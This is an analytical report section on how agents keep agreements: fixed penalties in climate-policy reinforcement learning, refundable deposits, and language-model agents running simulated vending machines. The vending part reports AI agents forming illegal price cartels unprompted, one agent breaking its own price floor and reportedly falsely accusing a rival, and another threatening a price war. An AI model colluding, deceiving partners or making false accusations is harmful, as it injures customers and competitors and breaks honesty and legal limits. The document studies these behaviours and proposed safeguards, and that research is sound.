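Agents could not breach the compiled contracts in CT-Bench, because the software moved the chips itself. A pact can also let agents breach and lose an amount they know in advance, such as a penalty or a deposit they have already paid. In this section, somebody else sets that amount, whereas the agents in *CoopEval* wrote payments into their own contracts.

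### Climate promises with a fixed penalty

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) trained four identical agents to set climate policy for four imaginary countries from 2016 to 2085. Each year, each agent chooses an effort of 0, 0.5 or 1 on energy, methane and land use, and decides how much to spend on protecting against climate damage. A neural network trained to imitate a climate model estimates the warming caused by the emissions.

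Each agent bears the cost of its own emissions cuts, while all four share the cooler climate. In a test with fixed strategies, each agent scored −21.78 when all made the same effort. Scores are negative because they count costs. When one agent did less, its score improved to −21.69 and the other three agents' scores each fell to −21.87.

Before acting, every agent sends each of the others an offer that covers only methane. The sender promises a level of effort and requests a level in return, and the other agent accepts or rejects the offer. An agent with several agreements must meet the highest level it has agreed to, so one that has promised 0.5 to one partner and 1 to another must make an effort of 1. It can then agree to any other request without having to do more, so the number of accepted offers is a poor measure of how ambitious the agreements are.

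The protocol follows RICE-N, a model introduced in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022). There the software blocks any effort below the agreed level. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues let agents fall short and pay for it. Up to a scaling factor, an agent's reward for the year is

r = −(D + C + F),

where D is the climate damage it suffers, C is what it spends on cuts and protection, and F is the penalty. If m is its methane effort and M is the effort it owes, F equals a fixed amount c when m is less than M, and zero otherwise. Nobody receives the penalty, so it is a pure loss to the group.

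### What the penalty changed

The table shows ranges over three training runs at a medium level of climate damage. The group's reward excludes the penalties themselves. For comparison, the fixed strategy of equal effort gave the group a reward of −87.1 and a peak warming of 1.51°C.

| Penalty | Group's reward | Peak warming | Average effort agreed, per agent | Offers accepted, per agent | Commitments broken |
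|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56°C | not given | not given | n/a |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.11 to 0.68 | 21 to 121 | 5 to 15 of 69 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C | 0.19 to 0.83 | 3 to 138 | none |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.00 to 0.32 | 0 to 117 | none |

Without a penalty, the agents scored lower than the equal-effort strategy and shared the work unevenly, with individual shares of the group's cuts ranging from 13 to 46 per cent. A low penalty narrowed that range to 19–33 per cent and raised the group's score above that of the equal-effort strategy.

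The paper doesn't give the size of any penalty, but the low one was probably tiny. Agents that broke 5 to 15 commitments lost a combined 0.05 to 0.15, or about 0.01 per breach. In the test with fixed strategies, an agent that did less for 70 years gained only 0.09 in total, or roughly 0.001 a year. (The per-breach and per-year figures are this report's calculations.) If that yearly gain is typical, even the low penalty made breaches unprofitable, and the remaining breaches may come from imperfect learning.

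A high penalty made agents more reluctant to commit. They kept every commitment they made, but the most ambitious agent's average commitment fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The loss in welfare is less certain. The best high-penalty run scored better than the worst low-penalty run, so a single bad run out of three could account for most of the apparent decline.

Peak warming is harder to explain. It was almost the same under the high penalty as under the medium one, although agents promised much less under the high penalty. They must have made emissions cuts that no agreement required, perhaps through energy and land use, which the agreements don't cover. So holding agents to their promises may not have been the main way the penalty reduced warming.

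### Why an honest agent might refuse

An agent that is certain to keep its word can ignore the size of the penalty, but a learning agent will sometimes break its word because it has to try actions at random to find out which ones earn the most reward. Suppose it picks each of the three effort levels (0, 0.5 and 1) equally often, and the penalty for falling short is c. If it has promised an effort of 1, it falls short two-thirds of the time and loses an average of 2c/3 a year. It loses an average of c/3 if it has promised 0.5, and nothing if it has promised 0. The higher the penalty, the faster it learns to promise 0, before it has learned to keep a promise.

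This argument is new, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues didn't test it. The learning agents that came to refuse good contracts in the prisoner's dilemma fell into a similar trap. Another safe habit is to make full effort every year, since that satisfies any promise. Agents that learned this habit in training would keep warming low even with few agreements in force.

If this explanation is right, the designer could train agents under a small penalty and raise it later. But deployed agents also sometimes misjudge a target, which gives their operators the same reason to avoid ambitious promises.

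### The same price for every breach

The penalty c is the same however far an agent falls short. The example below shows how this affects an agent that has promised full effort. As in the climate model, cost rises with the square of effort, so half the effort costs a quarter as much. The numbers are invented and leave out the small benefit an agent gets from its own cuts.

| Effort made | Cost of the effort | Total with a fixed penalty of 8 | Total with a penalty of 4 per half-step |
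|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Under the fixed penalty, the agent does best to make no effort, because it loses the same 8 points as it would for making half the effort. The graded penalty also deducts 8 points for no effort, but it leads the agent to make half the effort.

The advantage of a fixed penalty is that it can be smaller if the designer knows what a breach is worth. Any amount above 12 secures full effort, whereas the graded penalty has to exceed 9 per half-step, or 18 for doing nothing, because the first half-step down from full effort saves the agent the most. But if the designer guesses too low, the agent abandons its promise completely. In the lake example, a fine of 20 fish for exceeding the cap in the last round stops an agent from taking 11 fish instead of 10, but an agent that takes 60 still gains 30 after the fine.

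Economists who study crime call the remedy marginal deterrence, which means raising the penalty with each further step of wrongdoing. Stigler made an early case for it in 1970, using the example of a thief who faces the same punishment for a small theft as for a large one. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, found that steeper sanctions in American states were associated with less severe crimes. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, concluded that the law should leave some very minor acts unpunished. A harvest agreement could likewise set no penalty for exceeding the cap by a fish or two, which would also spare agents that miscount.

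RICE-N also includes a graded design, a climate club whose members agree on a minimum effort and charge outsiders a tariff that grows with how far they fall short of it (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* that both the club and the two-sided offers reduced warming substantially for a small loss of output.

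Making the fine rise with the size of the violation did not lead people to promise more restraint in the experiment reported in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025). The experiment put 371 people in groups of three. Each player chose how much to produce, and higher total production raised the risk that a disaster would wipe out a player's earnings for the round. In some groups, players could pledge a limit, vote on the pledges and then decide individually whether to join. In some of those groups, members also paid a fine of 8 units for every unit they produced above their pledge.

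| Groups without peer ratings | Average production | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier output | Choices within the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |

The best level for the group was 19.2. Fines improved compliance, but mostly with pledges that committed players to nothing. Fewer players joined, though that drop could be chance. Del Ponte and colleagues had predicted this from theory, because a player who expects to pay a fine can stay out or pledge too little.

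The climate agents faced the same temptation, yet low and medium penalties helped them, possibly because each of their offers ties a promise to a request. An agent that rejects an offer therefore also gives up its partner's effort. The people in the experiment, by contrast, chose their own limits and benefited from the others' restraint whether or not they joined.

### Money held until the end

A penalty works only if somebody can collect it. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, notes that enforcement must be both credible and strong enough to deter violations, which is difficult among sovereign states. A deposit is paid in advance, so nobody has to collect the money after a violation.

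*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) uses deposits to solve the last-round problem. The mechanism adds a loss after the final round, so a breach in that round is still penalized and cooperation doesn't unravel backwards from it.

In each round, the players act, see what everyone did and collect their payoffs. Each then decides whether to pay a set sum to a neutral holder. When the game ends, the holder returns the deposits to everyone except the first player to break the pact. Skipping a payment also counts as a breach. After any breach, the players stop cooperating and stop paying deposits.

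The earlier prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. Suppose it is played for three rounds, and each player deposits 1.1 points after each of the first two. In round 3, a cooperator gets 3 points and its 2.2 back, for a total of 5.2, while a defector loses its deposits and gets 5. A player who defects in round 1 gets 5 points and then 1 in each later round, for a total of 7, compared with 9 for cooperating throughout. (These are new calculations.) Each player therefore does best to cooperate and make the deposits.

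The general theorem applies to any plan that every player would follow in an endless game because a player who broke it would end cooperation and lose strictly more than they gained. For every sufficiently long game with a known end, some schedule of deposits then makes following the plan a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The proof splits the game into early and final rounds. In the early rounds, the prospect of losing future cooperation is enough to deter a breach, as it is in the endless game. The refund is needed only in the final rounds, and the number of these doesn't grow with the length of the game.

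Players can afford to build up a large enough refund, although deposits earn no interest and a player that values later payoffs less loses something by waiting. If a player weights each round at δ times the one before, depositing d every round costs it at most d/(1 − δ) in present value, however long the game lasts, while the total deposited keeps growing. With δ = 0.9 and a deposit of 1 point per round, a player builds up a stake of 100 points over 100 rounds at a present cost of at most 10 points.

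The game lengths guaranteed by the proof are much longer than necessary. When Salizzoni and colleagues computed the cheapest schedule for versions of the prisoner's dilemma from earlier research, two or three rounds were enough for most.

### How large the deposit has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma, the refund must be at least the gain from one breach in the final round. In the example above, that is 5 − 3 = 2. This minimum does not depend on how patient the players are or how long the game lasts.

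At exactly that amount, a player is indifferent between keeping the pact and breaking it, so a small error could lead it to break the pact. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest a safety margin, which requires a larger stake and earlier payments. Impatient players prefer to pay late, but early payments make it costly to withdraw halfway through.

The stake also has to be larger if the group wants a milder response to a breach. In a public goods game, the other players could reduce their contributions instead of stopping them. Everyone, including the cheat, then keeps part of the benefit, so cheating is more attractive and a larger refund is needed to prevent it.

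Under the theorem, a forfeited deposit can go to anyone except the offender. The holder may keep it or share it among the other players. Both choices cause problems in practice, because a holder that keeps the money gains from declaring a breach, and players that share it gain from accusing one another.

### A deposit for the lake

The paper also applies deposits to a shared harvest. Several players draw on one stock, which regrows from whatever they leave behind. Each unit sells for a fixed price P but costs c(S) to harvest, and this cost rises as the stock S falls. A player that takes h units earns

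(P − c(S)) × h.

When the stock is held at a good level, the gain from a breach is proportional to the catch, so the most profitable breach is to take as much as possible. This gain has an upper limit because the stock is limited. Salizzoni and colleagues argue that the earlier proof requires only this limit. In their scheme, players deposit a constant sum each round while they keep to the plan. A player who breaches it loses their stake, and the players then scramble for what is left. The paper gives no numbers, and it offers a general theorem for games with a changing stock only as a conjecture.

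In the five-agent lake, assume that the agents value all rounds equally, that everyone sees every catch, and that the others receive their agreed catch even if one agent tries to take everything else. A cheat can then take 60 fish from a full lake, emptying it. An agent that breaches with k rounds still to come gains 50 extra fish at once but loses 10 fish in each of those rounds. The holder must therefore already have a stake of at least 50 − 10k fish to cancel the net gain.

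The table compares the constant cap with the better plan described earlier, in which the agents split the last 100 fish equally.

| Stake needed before | Cap of 10 in every round | Cap of 10, then an equal split in round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Round 9 | 20 | 10 |
| Round 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Round 11 | 40 | 30 |
| Round 12 | 50 | 0 |

Under the constant cap, an agent can build up its 50 fish by depositing about 4.5 after each of the first 11 rounds. If it waits as long as possible, it has to hand over its whole catch from round 7 to round 11.

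The plan with the final split leaves each agent ten fish better off and needs a deposit of only 30 fish, made as 3 fish after each of the first 10 rounds. A rule that forbids agents to empty the lake at the end therefore leaves them with fewer fish and needs a larger deposit to enforce.

### When the holder can't be sure

Salizzoni and colleagues assume that the holder of the deposits sees every action. If it catches a cheat only with probability p, the stake for the constant cap has to rise to 50/p fish. At p = 0.5 that is 100 fish, nearly all of the 110 that an honest agent has caught before the last round. If p is below about 0.45, an agent can't cover the stake even by depositing its whole catch. If the holder checked one of the five agents at random, it would catch a cheat with probability 0.2, and the stake would have to be 250 fish.

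The holder can do better by keeping everyone's deposit whenever the total catch is too high. A cheat then loses its own 50 fish for certain, even though nobody knows which agent cheated. Contracts that only move payments between players can't do this. But the four innocent agents lose their deposits too, and an agent that expects another to cheat can't save its deposit by limiting its own catch. The holder would also have to keep the forfeited deposits, which gives it a strong reason to report a breach that never happened.

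The players don't have to trust one another, but they must trust the holder to follow the refund rule and remain solvent. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism moves the need for commitment rather than removing it, and propose that a smart contract could hold the money. Code on a blockchain would apply the refund rule as written, but it would still need an accurate record of what each agent caught. An agent that can falsify that record can keep both its extra fish and its deposit.

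Agents also need something to deposit. If each can deposit no more than it earns in a round, it may be impossible to secure a plan that pays one agent nothing for long stretches. In the paper's example of players taking turns with a shared resource, adding players makes each wait longer before earning anything, while those waiting are still tempted every round to use it out of turn. Letting agents deposit outside funds would help those that have some, but might exclude the rest.

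In theory, agents would agree to pay deposits, partly because a single missing payment ends cooperation for everyone. Experiments with people suggest that this all-or-nothing condition matters. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) found that deposits brought groups close to full efficiency when everybody had to join, but worked far less well, and sometimes did harm, when only some did. In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that even deposits too small to deter a breach increased cooperation, apparently by helping people coordinate.

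Salizzoni and colleagues leave experiments with their mechanism to later work. A learning agent might respond to a large deposit as the climate agents seem to have responded to a high penalty. While it is still exploring, it will often breach the agreement by accident and lose its deposit, so it could learn to refuse the deposit before it discovers what cooperation is worth.

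## A price agreement among competing vending-machine agents

Competing sellers can also restrain themselves by agreeing not to charge less than a certain price. Sellers who do this form a cartel, which is illegal in the United States and many other countries. Language-model agents running simulated vending machines have formed cartels without being asked to.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied vending-machine agents with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on realistic business tasks. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, they had 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, each run a vending machine for a simulated year with the goal of maximising profit. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices,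 set retail prices and handle complaints. It paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text it processed, including its own reasoning.

In some runs, a single agent had the market to itself. In others, four agents competed and could email one another. The instructions neither told the agents to act illegally or unethically nor forbade it.

The design resembles Andon's public benchmark, Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its final balance averaged over five simulated years, in which some suppliers try to cheat it. In the benchmark's competitive version, Arena, each agent has its own machine and can undercut its rivals or negotiate deals with them (AI Engineer, 2026).

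### The Bay Street Triumvirate

In one of the Harvard runs, three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. When one member discovered that another was selling below the cartel's price, it called this a "declaration of war", and the alliance broke up.

The Harvard Gazette doesn't report who proposed the cartel, what price its members agreed on, or how often agents colluded across the study. The episode shows that agents can set up a price agreement and catch a member cheating, but not how common this is.

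*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper by Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, reproduces Wikipedia's list of what a cartel has to do. Its members must agree on terms, monitor one another, punish cheats and stop outside sellers from expanding. The Triumvirate managed the first two but had trouble punishing cheats. It may also have had trouble with outside sellers, because the market had four sellers and the one outside the cartel could undercut the other three without breaking a promise.

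### One cent below the floor

A later test by Andon Labs shows more clearly how such a pact begins and fails. It put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on the same busy San Francisco street. According to Vending Times, they could email one another under pseudonyms.

All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and argued that at this price they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The other two agreed. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. (These details come from a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.)

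*Капитализъм без осемчасов работен ден*, a commentary on the Bulgarian website Pogled.info, reports that Opus sold nothing that day and matched the $2.14 price the next. It says Sol then complained to the simulation's management that Opus was harming competition, and asked for a fine and a disqualification. Other reports don't confirm these details. If they are accurate, Sol made a false accusation against a rival, much as the badly behaved fishing agents did when they could report one another.

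Vending Times counts 11 agreements broken by Opus, two by Sol and one by Kimi, but it isn't known how many agreements each model made, so these counts can't be turned into rates. Vending Times also credits Opus with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to Pogled.info, however, that balance comes from the test in which Opus ran a machine alone and had no rivals to cheat, so it would not show that cheating was profitable.

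Opus also tried to become a wholesaler to its competitors. According to Pogled.info, Opus offered them discounts if they kept to minimum retail prices, and threatened a price war when they refused. Such a discount is a side payment that a competitor would lose by pricing below the minimum, so it would have given the price floor some of the enforcement that Sol's emailed version lacked.

### The same temptation as in the lake

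A price floor works much like a harvest cap. Each member gives up profitable sales, and all earn more as long as nobody cheats.

To see how strong the temptation is, suppose three machines serve 90 customers a day, who all buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. The wholesale price is $1.50, as in the Andon test, but the customers are invented.

| Prices | One seller's daily profit | Daily profit of each of the other two |
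|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |
| All charge $1.51 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

A seller that undercuts the floor by one cent triples its sales and earns an extra $38.10 a day. If the others respond with a price war that takes everyone down to $1.51, each seller earns $19.20 a day less than at the floor. The gain from one day of unnoticed undercutting therefore offsets the loss from about two days of price war, so a cartel that is slow to spot cheating has to threaten a long price war.

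If there is no fixed end and trading continues after each day with probability d, the threat of a permanent price war makes the floor self-enforcing when d is at least about 0.66. The threshold in the lake was higher, at 5/6, because emptying the lake multiplied an agent's catch by six, while undercutting multiplies a seller's profit by about three. But a simulated year has a fixed end, so the backward induction that threatened the fishing pact applies here too. Real customers would be less sensitive to a one-cent difference, which would make small breaches less tempting.

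Undercutting does less lasting damage than overfishing, which leaves fewer fish to breed. An agent that undercuts takes a day's customers from its rivals, but the same number of customers come the next day. If the other sellers match $2.14, each loses only 30 cents a day. Most of the harm to the cartel comes from its own retaliation, so members have good reason to restore the agreement, and a cheat has some reason to expect they will.

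Some simulated cartels last. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents announced their prices along with messages to one another. By the fifth turn they had settled on a price of 15, and one proposed keeping it to "avoid any unnecessary competition". They were still charging 15 in the tenth and last turn. The agents mentioned undercutting in none of their messages from those two turns, so they may have resisted the temptation or may not have looked for a better price.

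Messages make price agreements easier to reach, but sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without them. *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), an early experiment with language-model firms, found that prices came close to the cartel level when the firms could communicate. When they couldn't, prices settled lower, but still above the level expected under competition. The forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers in which every model tested used the messaging channel to agree on price floors and enforce them.

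### Who pays for the restraint

A price floor raises sellers' profits at their customers' expense. Suppose competition would have lowered the price of a drink to $1.60, and 120 people a day would have bought one. At a floor of $2.15, only 90 do. The sellers' combined daily profit rises from $12 to $58.50, a gain of $46.50. The 90 remaining customers pay $49.50 more in total. The 30 who go without also lose out, by $8.25 in total if the amounts they valued a drink at were spread evenly between $1.60 and $2.15. Customers would then lose $57.75 in all, which is $11.25 more than the sellers gain.

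Unlike a price agreement, a good harvest cap benefits buyers, even though nobody consults them. With a cap of 10, the five-agent lake supplies 600 fish over 12 rounds because the agents hold back. The agents that took everything in the first round supplied 100.

But the same agents could agree on a cap of 8 instead. From a full lake, that would reduce the supply to 480 fish without leaving the lake any fuller at the start of the next round, since it can't hold more than 100. If scarcity raised the price of fish by more than a quarter, the agents would earn more money from the smaller catch. The cap of 8 would then be a cartel, although it looks just like a conservation measure. (The fish figures follow from the lake's rules, and the price rise is hypothetical.)

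To judge whether an agreement is harmful, we therefore have to look beyond its form to how it affects people outside it. Most experiments with pacts between agents leave those people out. In *CoopEval*'s traveller's dilemma, contracts brought two sellers much closer to both charging the highest price. The cooperation score measures only the sellers' points, so a successful cartel counts as cooperation.

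### Mechanisms that would also hold a cartel together

The methods that protected the fishery would protect the price floor just as well. In the vending example, software that charged an undercutting seller $40 a day and gave the money to its rivals would make cheating unprofitable. A large enough refundable deposit could make it unprofitable on the last day of the year too. Publishing every seller's price exposes undercutting in the same way that publishing every agent's catch exposes overfishing.

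The guarantee that learning agents will sign the best available contract doesn't help customers either, because "best" is measured only by the rewards of the agents in the game. If the game contains three sellers and no customers, the best contract sets the price most profitable for the sellers. Prosocial agents also ignore customers if they count only the cartel's welfare.

Courts refuse to enforce cartel agreements, so members have to punish cheats themselves. That leaves cartels prone to the sort of breach that Sol committed after one email exchange. A platform that automatically enforces any contract its agents sign would remove this weakness. Refusing contracts that set minimum prices would not solve the problem, because sellers can get the same result by limiting quantities or dividing up the customers. A safer rule would require each contract to state which outsiders it affects and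 let their representative block it. This would take time and judgement, which automatic contracts are meant to save.

### What the logs show about intent

Soltes says that the misconduct in the Harvard study "was not an accident" and that the agents chose it deliberately to raise profits. The agents' messages clearly show that they knowingly coordinated, since they named their group and agreed on a price. The logs are weaker evidence of a guilty mind, and Soltes says only that they can sometimes be read as resembling one.

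Sol's proposal and price cut show that it broke its word, but not whether it meant to cheat when it wrote the email or noticed the opportunity afterwards. Only its reasoning from before the proposal could settle that. How the agents understood the task also matters. The standard Vending-Bench prompt tells a model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and a model that recognises a simulation may treat deception as part of the game.

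Models that refuse to collude raise similar questions. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs quotes Claude Opus 4.8 declining to fix prices because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Andon interprets the newer model's refusals as fear of consequences. The word "risky" fits that interpretation, but a model that wanted to follow the rules would write much the same sentence. The difference would matter if an agent were sure that nobody was watching, because fear of consequences would then give it no reason to refuse.

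### Proposed safeguards

American law already covers some of this behaviour. The Sherman Act, the main statute against cartels, requires an agreement between at least two independent actors. Hovenkamp explains in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that this requirement has long protected sellers who keep prices high without communicating. An email proposing a price floor of $2.15, followed by two acceptances, looks much more like an agreement. A court would still have to decide whether the companies behind the agents had agreed to anything, since their managers might never have seen the emails.

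Banning such emails would not stop silent collusion. Schwartz (2026) argues that even simple programs that copy competitors' prices can collude by accident, and that antitrust law can't reach them even on an expanded reading. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software, may point to another approach. *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, identifies three warning signs in the settlement, none of which depends on the software's intent: private data from competitors, continuous feedback from that data into prices, and features that discourage price cuts. On the firm's reading, the department can seek a court order when all three are present, without proving that anyone made a deal.

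Riemer and colleagues want AI agents to pass a certification before they make market decisions, because they think the agents are already good enough at colluding to undermine antitrust law. Their experiments include prompts that a certifier might examine. One defines a cartel and tells the agent to avoid collusion, and another makes low average market prices the agent's top priority.

A prompt's wording can affect the outcome even when the prompt doesn't mention collusion. PYMNTS describes a test by Jain and Kiran in which agents given a neutral prompt about efficiency divided the products perfectly within two rounds, while agents told to compete aggressively took five rounds to reach a partial split. Jain and Kiran therefore want regulators to audit the prompt as well as the algorithm.

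Warning agents about fines might backfire. Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested 12 language models in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* and found that stating a penalty can turn a legal duty into a calculation that favours breaking the law. In the vending example, a seller earns $19.20 a day more by colluding at $2.15 than by competing at $1.51, so collusion would still be more profitable after a small fine.

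Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold the managers who oversee an agent responsible for what it does, on the assumption that they will supervise it. But he notes that if a person has to check every decision, the business loses much of what it hoped to save by using the agent.
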